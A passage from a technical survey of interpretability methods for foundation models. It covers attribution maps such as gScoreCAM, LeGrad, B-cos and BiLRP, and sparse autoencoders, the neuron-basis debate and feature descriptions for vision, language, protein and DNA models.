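gScoreCAM speeds up an older method, ScoreCAM, which replaces gradients with experiments. ScoreCAM uses each channel as a mask, runs the masked image through the model, and weights the channel by the resulting score. On a large CLIP ResNet this takes 3,073 runs and 56 seconds per image. gScoreCAM keeps only the 300 channels with the largest average gradients and takes 7.4 seconds. On COCO, a collection of photographs that often contain several objects, Chen and colleagues drew a box around the brightest region and counted how often it matched the right object. gScoreCAM succeeded in 20.8% of cases, ScoreCAM in 20.4% and Grad-CAM in 11.6%. Picking 300 channels at random gave 18.6%, so most of the improvement over Grad-CAM comes from the masking experiments and little from the choice of channels.

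Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the gain does not carry over to transformers. On CLIP's ViT-B/32, gScoreCAM succeeded in 12.7% of cases, about the same as an existing transformer method. On ViT-B/16, Li and colleagues measured an overlap of 11.3% on one dataset, lower than the 17.4% for the inverted map that gScoreCAM was supposed to improve on.

LeGrad was designed for transformers. At each layer it averages the output vectors and compares the average with the caption's vector, or with a class's weights, to get a provisional score. It computes the gradient of this score with respect to the layer's attention weights, discards negative values, and averages the rest into one number per image square. The final map is the average over layers. On ImageNet photographs the map's overlap with the object was 58.7%, compared with 47.5% for CheferCAM, an earlier transformer method, and 44.5% for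 Grad-CAM. On a dataset with 5,827 labels LeGrad scored 48.4%, while the next best method scored 9.4%. LeGrad is nearly as fast as Grad-CAM.

These gains in finding objects don't show that a method is better at finding what the model relied on. Bousselham and colleagues also hid parts of the image in order of attributed importance and measured how quickly accuracy fell. On this test LeGrad practically tied with TextSpan, even though LeGrad's overlap with the objects was 18 points higher than TextSpan's 40.3%.

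*Explaining Visual-Language Foundation Models for Histopathology* (2026) compares attribution maps for three models of tissue images with regions that specialists had outlined. The overlap was low, but the regions the maps highlighted influenced the models' confidence more than the specialists' regions did, so a map that matched the specialists perfectly would have been a worse explanation of these models.

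A different approach changes the model so that it becomes easier to explain. In a B-cos network, each linear unit computes

$$|\cos(x, w)|^{B-1}\;\hat{w} \cdot x$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the weight vector scaled to length 1. With $B = 1$ this is an ordinary linear unit apart from the scaling. With $B = 2$, an input at 60 degrees to the weights produces half the output it otherwise would, so training favours weights that line up with patterns in the input. The network has no bias terms, and its whole computation reduces to $y = W(x)\,x$, with a matrix $W(x)$ that depends on the input. The contributions of the pixels therefore add up exactly to the class score.

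Training a foundation model this way from scratch would cost too much. *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) converts existing models instead. It rewrites the first layer to take six colour channels, which keeps the outputs the same but allows explanations in colour. It then sets the biases to zero and $B$ to 2, and fine-tunes the network to recover its accuracy.

Arya and colleagues tested the maps by pasting images of different classes into a grid and measuring how much of the positive attribution for a class fell in the right cell. An even spread would score 11% on a 3-by-3 grid. Converting a ResNet-18 raised its grid score from 21.4% to 87.6% and its accuracy from 69.6% to 71.5%. Across twelve classifiers, the grid score rose by between 32.7 and 71.0 points. These gains are relative to the unconverted network's own $W(x)\,x$, which is a weak baseline because it is close to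 gradient times input. But the converted models also beat Grad-CAM and other established methods on the two architectures where the team compared them.

Arya and colleagues also converted a CLIP ResNet-50 by training it to reproduce the original's image embeddings. Its explanations are exact for the converted model but less informative about the original CLIP, because the training rewarded similar embeddings even if the two networks computed them differently. The sharpest maps also explain a weighted average of the image's regions, favouring those most similar to the caption, rather than CLIP's image embedding.

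### The same encoder with a different head

In *How to Probe* (ICLR 2025), Gairola, Böhle and colleagues showed how much an attribution map depends on the head, although people often treat the map as a picture of what the encoder has learned. They froze encoders from several kinds of pretraining and trained two linear heads on each, one with cross-entropy, the standard loss for choosing one class out of many, and one with binary cross-entropy, which treats every class as a separate yes-or-no question. They then computed attributions for both heads and scored them on grids of images, as in the B-cos tests.

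For ResNet-50 encoders explained with LRP, the grid scores were:

| Pretraining | Ordinary cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 19% | 51% |
| BYOL | 48% | 66% |
| MoCo v2 | 50% | 80% |
| DINO | 52% | 92% |

Like DINO, BYOL and MoCo v2 learn from images without labels. Changing the loss had little effect on accuracy in the cases reported for vision transformers. With a frozen DINO transformer, for example, accuracy rose from 77.2% to 77.6%, while the grid score rose by 11.7 points under one attribution method and 5.3 under another.

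Gairola and colleagues suggest an explanation that follows from the formula for ordinary cross-entropy. It turns the scores $y_k$ into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_c = e^{y_c} / \sum_k e^{y_k}$. Adding the same vector $\Delta$ to every class's weights adds $\Delta \cdot z$ to every score, and the factor $e^{\Delta \cdot z}$ cancels:

$$\frac{e^{(w_c + \Delta)\cdot z}}{\sum_k e^{(w_k + \Delta)\cdot z}} = \frac{e^{w_c \cdot z}}{\sum_k e^{w_k \cdot z}}$$

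Suppose the first number in the representation responds to water and the second to a duck's bill, and both are 1. One classification head has weights (0, 2) for "duck" and (0, 0) for "gull". Another has (3, 2) and (3, 0). Both give "duck" a probability of 88%, and their probabilities match on every other image too. But an attribution of the duck score gives water nothing with the first head and more than the bill with the second. Because the heads make identical predictions, training does not favor either. Gairola and colleagues built two such equivalent heads on a real encoder, and their LRP maps scored 65.7% and 11.9%.

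Binary cross-entropy removes this freedom. It converts each score to a probability separately, so the second head would be over 95% confident that the photograph shows a gull, and training would penalise it. For a head already trained with ordinary cross-entropy, one can explain the difference between two classes' scores, in which $\Delta$ cancels. Subtracting the average weight vector from every class's weights also removes the arbitrary part, and the probabilities stay the same if one also subtracts the average constant from every class's constant. Neither step guarantees that the map will highlight the object.

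More complex heads can also help. A three-layer head made of B-cos units raised DINO's grid score under integrated gradients from 70% to 89%, and its accuracy from 70.6% to 73.1%. Ordinary multi-layer heads, however, consistently lowered the grid score on ImageNet, although they improved a related score on COCO. Binary cross-entropy consistently improved gradient times input and Grad-CAM only on B-cos encoders.

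A diffuse map therefore doesn't show that an encoder confuses objects with their backgrounds. The same DINO encoder produced both the 52% and the 92% scores, so it already had the information needed to separate the classes. Comparisons between encoders also depend on the loss. DINO leads BYOL by 4 points with one loss and by 26 with the other. Anyone reporting such a comparison should state how they trained the heads, and ideally repeat it with a second loss.

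### Attributing a similarity between two inputs

Image search, duplicate detection and much clustering use a frozen encoder without a head. The output is a similarity, $s = f(x) \cdot f(x')$. If $x'$ is fixed, $f(x')$ acts as the weights of a linear head on $f(x)$, so the methods above apply to $x$. Doing this for each image gives one map per image, but the maps don't show which part of one image matched which part of the other.

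The linear case shows why the natural unit is a pair. If $f(x) = Wx$, and $W_i$ is the $i$-th column of $W$, then

$$s = \sum_{i,\,i'} (W_i \cdot W_{i'})\; x_i\, x'_{i'}$$

Each term belongs to one input from each side. Take an encoder whose rows are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1), with $x = (1, 1, 1)$ and $x' = (1, 0, 1)$. The embeddings are (3, 2) and (3, 1), so the similarity is 9 + 2 = 11. The columns are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1), and the pairs contribute:

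| | $x'_1 = 1$ | $x'_2 = 0$ | $x'_3 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 1$ | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| $x_2 = 1$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $x_3 = 1$ | 2 | 0 | 5 |

Suppose the third input is a text stamp that appears on both images. The match between the two stamps contributes 5 of the 11, or about 45%. But the stamps also match other content, and all the pairs that include at least one stamp add up to 10, so removing both stamps leaves a similarity of 1. Anyone who reports that "45% of the similarity comes from the stamp" should add that this counts only the stamp-to-stamp match.

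Systems like CLIP use cosine similarity, which divides $s$ by the lengths of the two embeddings. The division leaves each pair's share unchanged, but removing the stamps changes the lengths as well as $s$. In the example, the cosine falls only from 0.96 to 0.71, so a large share in the table need not mean a large drop when the stamps are removed.

BiLRP, introduced by Eberle and colleagues, extends the table to deep encoders. A dot product is a sum over the $h$ numbers in the embedding, $s = \sum_m f_m(x)\, f_m(x')$. LRP can explain each of these numbers separately, giving relevances $R_{im}$ that add up to $f_m(x)$, and $R'_{i'm}$ for the other input. Substituting both sums gives

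$$s = \sum_m \Big(\sum_i R_{im}\Big)\Big(\sum_{i'} R'_{i'm}\Big) = \sum_{i,\,i'} \underbrace{\sum_m R_{im} R'_{i'm}}_{R_{ii'}}$$

The relevance of a pair is thus the product of two ordinary attributions, summed over the numbers in the embedding. It is high when both inputs push the same numbers in the same direction. The relevances of all pairs add up to exactly $s$ in networks whose units output either zero or a weighted sum without a constant. Real encoders usually have constants, so a user should check how far the total is from $s$.

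With $\gamma = 0$, BiLRP in such networks reduces to the second derivative of the similarity times both inputs:

$$R_{ii'} = x_i\, x'_{i'}\, \frac{\partial^2 s}{\partial x_i\, \partial x'_{i'}}$$

This baseline has the same noise problems as gradient times input. To compare it with the propagation method, Eberle and colleagues wrote a similarity function by hand, so that they knew the right explanation, and trained a network to copy it. Propagation with positive values of $\gamma$ gave better explanations than the baseline. Its main drawback is that an embedding of 512 numbers needs 512 propagation passes per input. Eberle and colleagues reduced the number of passes by adding a layer that compresses the embedding.

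BiLRP was used to check a model that compares scanned astronomical tables from historical books. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) later used it to trace similarity scores from medical and general image encoders back to text on the images.

### Pairs of image regions and words

A similar decomposition works when the inputs are a photograph and a caption with separate encoders $f$ and $g$. It can show whether "duck" in the caption matched the bird or the pond. BiLRP is only as reliable as its propagation rules, so it has the same problem with transformers. Integrated Jacobians avoid such rules. A Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every embedding number with respect to every input number. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), a survey, points out that BiLRP and integrated Jacobians both multiply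 two such tables together. Integrated Jacobians compute each table by averaging derivatives over inputs between a reference and the real one, as integrated gradients does.

For a reference image $r$ and a reference caption $q$, the pair attributions add up to

$$\big(f(x) - f(r)\big)\cdot\big(g(t) - g(q)\big) = s(x,t) - s(x,q) - s(r,t) + s(r,q)$$

where $t$ is the caption. This differs from $s(x,t)$ unless the references have almost no similarity to anything. CLIP gives most image-text pairs some similarity, including an image with an empty caption, so the choice of references matters.

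Shapley interactions reach pairs by hiding things, without derivatives. For an image region $i$ and a word $j$, one compares four versions of the input:

$$v(S \cup \{i, j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)$$

and averages the result over many sets $S$ of other visible parts. A positive value means that region and word raise the similarity more together than they do separately. In the stamp example, the similarity is 11 with both stamps, 3 with only the first, 4 with only the second and 1 with neither. This gives 11 − 3 − 4 + 1 = 5, the same as the table. Ordinary Shapley values split each pair's contribution between its two members, and so give the two stamps 3.5 and 4, or 7.5 of the 11 in total. For a linear encoder and a plain dot product, then, 5, 7.5 and 10 are all correct answers to different versions of the question "how much is due to the stamp?"

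Masking parts of both the image and the caption takes less computation when each has its own encoder. One can embed 1,000 masked versions of the image and 1,000 of the caption, then combine them by dot products to get a million similarity scores from 2,000 encoder runs. However, removing words may change what the caption means, as when "a pond without ducks" loses "without" and becomes "a pond ducks".

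### Objects instead of pixels

A 224-by-224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, too many for a person to interpret a separate Shapley value for each. Older software grouped neighbouring pixels of similar colour, which often split an object or merged part of it with the background. The segmentation model SAM can supply regions that mostly correspond to objects and their parts. Kazmierczak and colleagues describe several methods that use such regions, including Explain Any Concept, which combines SAM with Shapley values and a simpler substitute for the model being explained.

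Using a few regions makes Shapley values easier to read and faster to calculate. Suppose SAM finds a duck and the water around it. A classifier's "duck" score is 0 with both hidden, 0.5 with only the duck visible, 0.2 with only the water visible, and 0.9 with both visible. Revealing the duck adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.7 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.6. The water's Shapley value is 0.3, a third of the full score. With eight regions, an exact calculation needs only 256 runs of the classifier.

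The result depends on how the segmenter divides the image. If SAM merges the duck with its reflection, the explanation cannot separate them, even if the classifier treats them very differently. If it divides the duck into head and body, the duck's score is split between them, and the water may become the highest-scoring region although the classifier hasn't changed. Properties without an outline, such as blur, a colour cast or the scanner that produced an X-ray, never appear as regions. Hiding a region also leaves its shape visible, so the classifier may still identify a duck from a duck-shaped grey patch on a pond.

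Some of the studies that Kazmierczak and colleagues review check such explanations by deleting the highest-scoring regions and measuring the fall in accuracy. This shows whether those regions matter, but it can't distinguish the effects of features that the segmenter grouped into one region. Repeating the analysis with coarser and finer segments, or with a plain grid of squares, is an easy way to find out which conclusions depend on SAM.

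## Breaking a representation into features

Probes and attributions require a person to first pick a target, such as a property to test for or a class score to divide up. A sparse autoencoder learns its features from the representation alone, and people work out afterwards what each feature responds to.

### Why one unit responds to unrelated things

Many units in neural networks are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. For example, Anthropic (2023) describes a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, so we learn little about a picture from knowing that this neuron is active.

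The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which says that a model represents more features than it has numbers by giving each feature a direction in the whole space and letting the directions overlap a little. A space of 768 dimensions can hold only 768 directions at exact right angles to each other, but it can hold far more that are nearly at right angles. Two directions picked at random in this space usually have a cosine similarity within 0.07 of zero.

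A representation with only two numbers can hold three features, such as water along (0.87, 0.5), brick along (−0.87, 0.5) and fur along (0, −1). The second number is 0.5 for a patch of either water or brick, so it looks polysemantic. Taking the dot product with each direction and discarding negative results can still separate the features. A patch of water gives 1 for water and −0.5 for the other two, so only water remains. But a patch with both water and brick has the representation (0, 1), which gives 0.5 for each instead of 1. A patch with all three has the representation (0, 0), the same as an empty one. Superposition therefore works only if few features are present at the same time.

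### From 768 numbers to 38 features

Colin and colleagues used a typical configuration in the study of feature interpretability described earlier. For encoders the size of ViT-B/16, their autoencoders turn the 768 numbers of an image patch into 7,680 feature activations, of which only 38 (about 0.5%) can differ from zero. They then turn these back into 768 numbers. In its common form, the procedure is:

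1. Subtract a learned offset $b$ from the patch's vector $z$ and multiply the result by a matrix $W$, which gives 7,680 scores. This matrix is the autoencoder's own encoder and has nothing to do with the pretrained one.
2. Keep the 38 highest scores and set the rest to zero. This step is called top-k selection.
3. Multiply each remaining activation $h_j$ by its feature's direction $d_j$, a list of 768 numbers, then add up the results and the offset. This is the decoder.
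4. Measure the squared distance between the result $\hat z$ and the original $z$, and adjust the matrix, the directions and the offset to reduce it.

$$h = \mathrm{TopK}_{38}\big(W(z-b)\big), \qquad \hat z = b + \sum_j h_j d_j, \qquad L = \lVert z - \hat z \rVert^2$$

The matrix and the directions together have about 11.8 million parameters, a seventh as many as ViT-B/16. Colin and colleagues trained them without labels on every patch of the ImageNet photographs, about 250 million vectors.

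Because only 38 directions are available for each patch, the error is lowest when the directions match patterns that recur across many patches. The loss does not measure whether people can understand the resulting features, but the hope is that people have words for these patterns.

If a linear head reads the same vector, a feature's effect on the score is simple arithmetic. Apart from constants and the reconstruction error,

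$$w \cdot z \approx \sum_j h_j\,(w \cdot d_j)$$

If an open-water feature has an activation of 3 and its direction has a dot product of 0.4 with the classifier's "duck" weights, the feature adds 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 to the duck score. Colin and colleagues ranked features by an importance score of this kind and showed people only those that mattered most for the classifier's predictions.

### Layer, data, size and sparsity

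The natural layer for explaining a linear head is the one that feeds into it, because the arithmetic above applies there. Other layers may show features that this one doesn't. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the class token at different layers and different points in a vision transformer's training. The layer where a feature was easiest to detect moved during training, mostly in the early stages and more often towards earlier layers. Deeper layers settled sooner. Someone looking for a particular feature should therefore try several layers before concluding that the model lacks it.

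To train an autoencoder, one must choose which images to use and which vectors to take from each image. An autoencoder trained on ImageNet is unlikely to learn a feature for a hairline fracture, so one meant to explain an X-ray encoder needs to be trained on X-rays. Class tokens give features of whole images, and patch tokens give features that one can try to locate within an image.

The place where a feature fires is not always a reliable guide to what it describes, though. In CLIP's vision transformers, some patches, often in the background, carry information about the whole image, so a feature that fires on one of them may describe the scene rather than the patch's contents. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) shifted the crop by one patch, so that most patches contained the same pixels in slightly different surroundings. In ViT-B/16, attention to the patches that carry whole-image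 information moved by an average of 5.4 patches, compared with 2.5 for attention to the others. They repeat the shift for each feature and use how far its map moves to separate local features from global ones.

Vision studies usually learn 4 to 32 times as many features as the vector has numbers. Ro and colleagues used 24,576 features, with an average of 30 active per patch. The set of feature directions is called a dictionary. A larger dictionary has room for rarer and narrower features, but it takes longer to train and leaves people with more features to examine.

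Allowing more active features improves the reconstruction but lengthens the explanation. Stricter limits on the number of active features do not necessarily make the features cleaner. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured how much of the total activation each feature accounts for. In 17 of 18 combinations of autoencoder type and dictionary size for GPT-2 Small, stricter sparsity was associated with a greater concentration of activation in a few features. Across all the autoencoders evaluated, the ten features that fired most often accounted for a median of 7.8% of the total activation, and for more than 30% in some autoencoders.

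### Dead, split and absorbed features

Dead features, which never fire, are easy to count and usually easy to limit. Ro and colleagues use a common remedy, an additional loss that temporarily activates some of the dead features and trains them to reconstruct what the active features missed. In Colin and colleagues' six autoencoders, at most 2.5% of features were dead.

Splitting appears when one compares dictionaries of different sizes. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a golden retriever feature in a CLIP dictionary of 3,072 features. In a dictionary of 12,288 features trained by the same method, that feature corresponded to six features for details such as fur, tails, muzzles and puppies. Whether this is a failure depends on the purpose. Someone studying fine distinctions between breeds may want the six features, but anyone who finds only the tail feature and labels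 it "golden retriever" will misjudge when the model detects the breed.

Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose an autoencoder has a "bird" feature and a "duck" feature, and needs both to reconstruct a patch showing a duck. It can free one of its 38 places for active features by adding the bird direction to the duck feature and leaving the bird feature inactive. The reconstruction is just as good, and the autoencoder can use the freed place to reduce error elsewhere. The bird feature now fires on gulls and sparrows but not on ducks. Its strongest examples are all still birds, so looking at them won't reveal the gap, and one has to test the feature on every kind of bird to find it.

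Zhang and Wang describe a different problem they call sharding, in which several features add nearly the same direction to the reconstruction but fire in different contexts. In an autoencoder with about 65,000 features for the language model Pythia-160M, one feature fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". Their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74. In the sample, they fired 316 and 57 times, but only 7 times together. When Zhang and Wang added each direction to the model's activations on a set of test prompts, both raised the score of the same word by similar amounts (0.56 and 0.61). An explanation that names only the feature active on one input would make a general effect seem specific to one kind of word. Listing pairs of features with a cosine similarity above 0.7 is a quick way to find possible cases of sharding.

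Reconstruction can also be poor. The usual measure is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the vectors that the reconstruction reproduces. For CLIP, Colin and colleagues got 0.73, so the features failed to reproduce 27% of the variation, and a head may depend on some of it. The direct test is to give the head $\hat z$ instead of $z$ and measure how far its accuracy falls. But features that reconstruct the vectors well can still be hard to understand. SigLIP had the highest $R^2$, 0.90, and nearly the lowest score when people tried to predict where its features fire.

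### Whether two runs find the same features

Training starts from random numbers, so a second run on the same data may end with different features. Colin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder for each encoder and counted a feature as matched if its cosine similarity with some feature in the second run was above 0.5.

| Encoder | $R^2$ | Dead features | Matched in the second run |
|---|---|---|---|
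| ViT-S, trained on labels | 0.71 | 1.0% | 65% |
| ViT-B, trained on labels | 0.72 | 0.0% | 80% |
| CLIP | 0.73 | 2.5% | 50% |
| DINOv3 | 0.82 | 0.0% | 51% |
| DINOv2 | 0.80 | 0.0% | 84% |
| SigLIP | 0.90 | 0.0% | 77% |

A similarity of 0.5 is far above chance but allows an angle of 60 degrees, so these figures are generous. Leaving out the unmatched features changed the encoders' interpretability scores by at most 3.3 points and lowered CLIP's score. People found the features that only one run produced about as easy to understand as the others. A feature that makes sense to people may therefore belong to only one of many possible ways to divide up the representation.

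The example with two numbers shows one way training can go wrong. A patch of water and brick is exactly 1 × water + 1 × brick, but the dot products gave 0.5 for each. A fixed matrix cannot give the right activations for every such pair, so training adjusts the directions using wrong activations. Sparse coding, the older technique that Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared with probes, avoids this by searching for the best activations for each vector separately.

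Choi and colleagues add two corrections that make the method work with larger dictionaries. After the search chooses the active features, they re-estimate the strengths of those features without the sparsity penalty, which otherwise makes them too small. They also penalise features that are active together and point in nearly the same direction. They compare the method with six types of sparse autoencoder on CLIP, DINOv2 and two small language models, with three dictionary sizes, three levels of sparsity and three runs of each.

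Matched features from different runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.84 with the new method and about 0.71 with the sparse autoencoders. The average correlation between their activations was 0.78 with the new method and about 0.57 with the sparse autoencoders. The best sparse autoencoder came within 2% of the new method on cosine similarity but was further behind on activation correlation. The new method takes more computation to train, and Choi and colleagues have not tested it on models with billions of parameters.

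Consistency between runs can also be misleading. Removing the penalty for similar directions raised the CLIP score from 0.78 to 0.85, but 5,564 of the 12,288 features were then duplicates, compared with one when the penalty was used. In artificial data with known features, more consistent methods also recovered the true features better, with a correlation of 0.90 for directions. But real activations may not be sums of a few directions, in which case two runs could produce the same wrong answer.

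Archetypal sparse autoencoders instead require each direction to be a weighted average of vectors that the encoder produced, so training cannot place features in parts of the space without data. Fel and colleagues proposed this in 2025 and reported more consistent dictionaries. Choi and colleagues point out that studies of consistency have used different dictionary sizes, sparsity levels and training procedures, and their own comparison did not include the archetypal version, so it is unclear which remedy works better.

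### Good scores for the wrong reasons

Researchers have also trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. On common overall measures, including how well a language model can describe the features, these autoencoders can look about as good as those for trained models. The text itself may contain sparse patterns that a random network preserves, or the random network may create them. Some features of trained models clearly come from learning, especially the more abstract ones, but average scores don't measure how many. The obvious baseline is to randomize the pretrained model's weights, repeat the analysis and see which results disappear.

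A high reconstruction score is even weaker evidence. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, September 2026) tested three types of autoencoder on three image encoders and three collections of photographs. All 27 combinations reproduced at least 89% of the variation. To test whether the features were understandable, the study had a language model describe them from captions of image patches and then predict their activations on other images. The average correlation between predicted and real activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. No standard measure, including reconstruction, correlated strongly with this result.

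The features are only part of the reason the correlations were low. Each caption covered a sixteenth of the image and lost much of the visual detail. Two of the three types were also hardly sparse. One had about 50% of its features active at once and an average correlation of 0.26, and the other had about 20% active and averaged 0.08. The third type had 0.8% active, close to Colin and colleagues' configuration, and averaged 0.35.

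Zhang and Wang's tests, published in October 2026, suggest that averaging over features can hide mixed ones among the most active features. The tests covered over 28,000 features sampled from more than 600 autoencoders for language models. A language model described each feature, then used the description to rank three passages by how strongly the feature activates on them. The order was right 61.8% of the time for the quarter of features that account for most of the activation, and 64.1% of the time for the rest. Random guessing would get the order right one time in six.

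The difference is small and was absent in two of the seven types of autoencoder, but it reached 5.1 points for the top-k type. The dominant features also had more near-duplicates, typically 1.64 times the average number. These features appear in the most explanations, so a report on an autoencoder should give their scores separately.

### The case for single neurons

Sparse autoencoders became popular because researchers thought single neurons were too mixed to understand. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis.

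The neurons in this dispute are the hidden units inside each layer, not the 768 numbers of the representation. ViT-B/16 has 3,072 of these neurons in each of its twelve layers. An active neuron multiplies its own fixed vector of 768 numbers by its activation and adds the result to the representation. In this respect neurons resemble the features of a sparse autoencoder, with the advantages that the model uses them in its computation and that they don't change from one analysis to the next. Their contributions still overlap in the final 768 numbers, which also include what the attention layers add, so being able to interpret every neuron would not be enough to interpret each number.

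Cammarata's main evidence from vision comes from Inception v1. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes a new account in which the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both share. Early researchers could interpret almost no neurons in the network's last layer, which Cammarata blames on problems with the architecture, made worse by weak visualisation tools. With later improvements to the architecture, and the same model size and training data, Cammarata found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. This seriously challenges superposition as the explanation for that network's hard-to-interpret neurons, though whether a neuron is "easy to interpret" depends on who judges it and how.

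For language models, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Other work supports parts of this view. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons are as sparse as sparse autoencoder features and can be used to trace a language model's computations. Goodfire followed the essay with *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), in which Tigges, Kowal and colleagues argue that neurons are sparse, easy to describe briefly, and predictable.

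*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examines what neurons contribute to the output instead of what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on a question about a password-cracking tool and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The answers are John the Ripper and John, and in both cases the neuron adds "John". In the sampled cases, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This makes neurons useful for explaining what a model adds to its answer. But unrelated inputs can still make the same neuron fire, so explaining why the John neuron fired still requires looking at the question.

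Shone and Dunlap also found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

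Another obstacle is that even if each neuron has one clear job, a person cannot read an explanation that needs thousands of them. Goodfire found that keeping only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in one model raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on the loss to 23 open models and measured how many neurons each needs per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

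*Media Monitor* also gives two critics' reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Hilton's estimate doesn't directly contradict Cammarata, since knowing what each part does is different from knowing how the parts work together.

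For image encoders, though, a small piece of evidence favors sparse autoencoder features over neurons. In a pilot study by Colin and colleagues, 80 DINOv2 neurons scored 56, where 50 is chance. In their later study, DINOv2's sparse autoencoder features scored 71. The comparison is rough because the pilot was meant to set the number of features and trials. But neurons need no training, so anyone proposing a sparse autoencoder can easily test whether it improves on them.

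### Features shared between models

If CLIP and DINOv2 both have a feature for open water, one description might serve for both. Universal sparse autoencoders (Thasarathan et al., 2025) are trained on several models together to find such shared features. Each model has its own encoder matrix and decoder, but the features are common to all. One model's encoder converts its vector for an image into feature activations, and the decoders are trained to reconstruct every model's vector for that image from those activations.

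A shared feature shows only that information in one model predicts part of the activity in another on the images tested. The two models may respond to different things, since a duck feature in one can match a water feature in the other if ducks and water usually appear together in the images. A match also does not show that both models use the feature. Testing that requires removing it from each model and checking whether the same predictions change. Some of the agreement also comes from the method, because the training rewards features that serve all the models.

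A missing match is equally hard to interpret. When Colin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on CLIP, only half of the features from the first had a counterpart. If half of CLIP's features have no counterpart in DINOv2, the autoencoders alone may therefore explain the difference. Järve and colleagues had a similar problem when comparing layers and training stages. An autoencoder trained on one layer may miss a feature in another because the feature's direction has changed, while a newly trained autoencoder may not find the feature even if it is there. They therefore tried both and kept the higher similarity, which reduces false differences but makes chance matches more likely.

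One can also train a model to fit existing features. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this in systems where a small trained layer, the projector, passes image patches from a vision encoder to a language model. The language models already had sparse autoencoders trained on text, with labeled features. After ordinary training, the patches fit these features in the later layers of Gemma but not in Llama 3.1 8B. When Kravets and colleagues added the autoencoders' reconstruction error to the projector's loss, the labels of the most active features matched something in the image more than three times as often.

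Features that match because they were trained to match are weak evidence of what the vision encoder and the language model had in common beforehand. They can still be useful if they work as their labels suggest. Kravets and colleagues subtracted the direction for an object from the patches that showed it. This stopped the language model from mentioning the object more often than the best methods based on vision features alone did, an improvement of 35%. The choice of vision encoder strongly affected where the features activated. With Gemma-2-2B, the patch that activated a matched feature most strongly lay within the right object 93% of the time for DINOv2 and 20% of the time for CLIP.

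### Proteins and genomes

Hardly anyone can see what a set of amino acid sequences has in common, as most people can with photographs of water, so researchers compare the features of protein models with databases of what biologists already know. In *InterPLM* (2024), Simon and Zou trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2, a model that learned to fill in hidden amino acids in protein sequences. They measured how well each feature's activity predicts which amino acids carry a given annotation in Swiss-Prot, an expert-maintained database.

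Simon and Zou found that up to 2,548 autoencoder features per layer matched known biological concepts, such as binding sites and structural motifs, and together they covered up to 143 concepts. Among single neurons, at most 46 per layer matched, covering 15 concepts. Part of this gap arises because an autoencoder has many times more features than the layer has neurons, and so more chances to find a match. With thousands of features and hundreds of annotations, some pairs will also agree by chance, so the matches need to be checked on proteins that were not used to find them. A feature without a match may be meaningless, or it may respond to something missing from the database. Simon and Zou also used features to suggest missing annotations.

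Chiaburu and colleagues describe a related study by Gujral and colleagues (2025), who compared ESM-2 features with standard categories of protein function. Gujral and colleagues also had a language model describe the features and predict their activations. The predictions correlated with the real activations at about 0.66 for whole proteins and 0.63 for single amino acids, well above the results for images. The studies used different language models and chose their features differently, so the higher correlations don't show that protein features are clearer in general.

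The same approach works on DNA models. Brixi and colleagues (2025) applied a sparse autoencoder to Evo 2, a model trained on genomes from across the tree of life. They found features for the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of genes, for sites where regulatory proteins bind, and for prophages, which are viral DNA inserted into a bacterium's genome. The prophage feature was also active on the short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria keep for their CRISPR defence against viruses. These activations would look like errors if the feature were compared only with prophage annotations, but they suggest that it responds to viral DNA more generally.

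## Describing features in words with a second model

A sparse autoencoder's features come without labels, and there are too many for people to study each one. Researchers therefore use a second pretrained model to describe what a feature responds to. Most of these methods need only one activation value per input, so they can also describe single neurons.

### Matching a neuron to a word

Bau and colleagues introduced the first automatic method, Network Dissection, in 2017. It uses Broden, a set of images in which people have marked the pixels belonging to each concept. The method enlarges a neuron's activation map to the size of the image and keeps only the areas where the activation is in the neuron's top 0.5% across the dataset. It then measures how much these areas overlap with those marked for each concept, and counts the neuron as a detector of the concept if the overlap is above 0.04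 on a scale from 0 to 1. Marking pixels is expensive, and the method can't find any concept that Broden leaves out.

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, replaced the marked pixels with CLIP. Their method needs only unlabelled images and a list of words, which users can choose independently:

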